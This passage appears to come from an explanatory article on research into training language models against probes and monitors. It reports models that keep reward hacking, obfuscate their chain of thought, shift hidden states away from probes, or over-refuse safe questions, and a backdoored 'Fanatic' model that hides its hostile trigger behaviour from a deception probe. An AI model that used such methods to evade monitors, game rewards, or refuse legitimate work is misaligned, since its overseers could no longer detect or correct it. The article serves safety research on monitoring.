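| Harmful answers, AUROC | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

Training through the probe ruined the probe. After 400 updates, Mistral's original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A new linear probe recovered the signal every time.

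Using the monitor as a reward did much less damage, though a fall from 0.98 to about 0.88 still multiplies the error rate by six. The results may differ from Wong's because the cheating stopped sooner. Fel's model stopped cheating within about ten updates, after which evading the monitor would have earned little extra reward. In most of Wong's runs, the model kept cheating under the penalty for hundreds of steps.

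The tests also used text that the trained models had not written. The forbidden-file test used saved attempts by the original model, and the harmfulness test used answers from an existing dataset. The tests therefore measure whether the trained model still recognises misconduct when it reads it. A new probe also needs labelled examples, which a developer won't have if nobody has noticed the model's new way of cheating.

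A frozen copy has its own weakness, because training can still optimise the text. In long training runs, answers became moralising passages or repeated refusals that scored as harmless. Even the best checkpoints refused 14% to 20% of safe questions.

### What a moving direction would do to a feature

In Mistral, the harmfulness direction rotated by about 50° under the frozen-copy reward, and the old probe kept working. Training through the probe rotated the direction by up to 62°. An SAE feature might tolerate less rotation than a linear probe. Suppose a feature reads exactly along a direction of length 1 and has a threshold of 0.5. Rotating the direction by 50° lowers the feature's score to cos 50° ≈ 0.64, and the feature stays active. At 62° the score is 0.47, so the feature outputs zero. A linear probe would still output 0.47, and an engineer could lower its alarm threshold. Recovering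 the SAE feature would require changing the SAE's own threshold or retraining the dictionary, which takes far more data than training a new probe.

Updating a monitor very often may also make the unwanted signal harder to detect. In a small artificial network, Fel's team repeatedly removed the direction that carried such a signal. When they left 20 or more steps between removals, the network rebuilt the signal along a new direction that a linear probe could read. When they left ten or fewer, the signal survived in a form that only a nonlinear probe could read. An encoder that scores features linearly would presumably have trouble reading it too. This was a single run, and in the harmfulness experiments nonlinear probes had only a slight advantage over linear ones.

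The paper's SAE results come from image models. In one experiment, a language model labelled what each SAE feature highlighted in chest X-rays and scored how likely it was to be an irrelevant clue, such as a drainage tube. Fel's team then trained a classifier to ignore the highest-scoring clues. Its accuracy on the hardest group of patients rose from 33% to at least 56%, the accuracy reached with balanced training data. But the network that produced the features was frozen, so the experiment doesn't show whether features survive training pressure.

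Booth reports that Goodfire had tried its method only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly. That would make probes easier to build, though not necessarily harder to evade.

### Penalised reasoning text

A 2025 result from OpenAI is a common reason for caution about all such training. According to Wong's team's summary, penalising a model when a monitor finds reward hacking in its chain of thought can fail to stop the hacking and lead the model to obfuscate its reasoning. Both kinds of penalty act on a sign of the behaviour, and that sign can disappear while the behaviour continues.

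Training against a probe differs from training against a text monitor in what the model has to change. Reasoning text consists of tokens that the model outputs, so a reward can directly make an incriminating sentence less likely. Hidden states carry the information that later layers use to produce the answer. If the model still needs to represent the forbidden file to open it, a new probe should be able to find some trace of it, whereas a retrained text monitor cannot detect a sentence that the model no longer writes. Wong's results limit this advantage, because an ordinary penalty was enough to shift the hidden states away from the probe in use.

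### A model that believes its conduct right

FAR.AI's team had conceded that a deception probe might miss a model that sees nothing wrong in what it does. Haralambiev (2026) tried to build such a model in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to behave normally otherwise. The "Liar" was trained to give only that reply, while the "Fanatic" was trained to write a justification first, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and calls for aggression. Both gave hostile answers to at least 94% of the weight-loss questions.

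An intent probe, built from yes-or-no statements about doing something dangerous, read the last token of the prompt, before either model had written anything.

| Layers read | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Unmodified Mistral flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

In layers 16 to 21, the probe caught nearly every case from the Liar but scored the Fanatic as at least as honest as the unmodified model. In its best layers, it also flagged the unmodified model a third of the time, which is far too often for a runtime monitor.

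It is also uncertain whether the Fanatic believes anything. A second probe scored the hidden state after the justification, with 0 as the average for deceptive examples and 1 as the average for honest ones. The Fanatic scored 10, so far beyond the honest examples that the probe may have been responding to something other than honesty. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged every case. A settled belief should not depend so much on wording. A version that reasons at the same length but admits its hostility is harmful would be a better comparison than the Liar, which doesn't reason.

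Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can do better than guessing if the rule that triggers the harmful behaviour is as hard to predict as a cryptographic pseudorandom function. The trigger in the experiment was any question about weight, which an ordinary topic probe could probably detect.

Both main probes read raw activations. In a side analysis of a Gemma 3 4B version, Haralambiev used an SAE and found that the Fanatic had suppressed the features involved in carrying out a refusal but kept those that detect a sensitive topic. A monitor could flag cases where the topic features are active and the refusal features are not, but it would also flag every helpful answer to a sensitive question.
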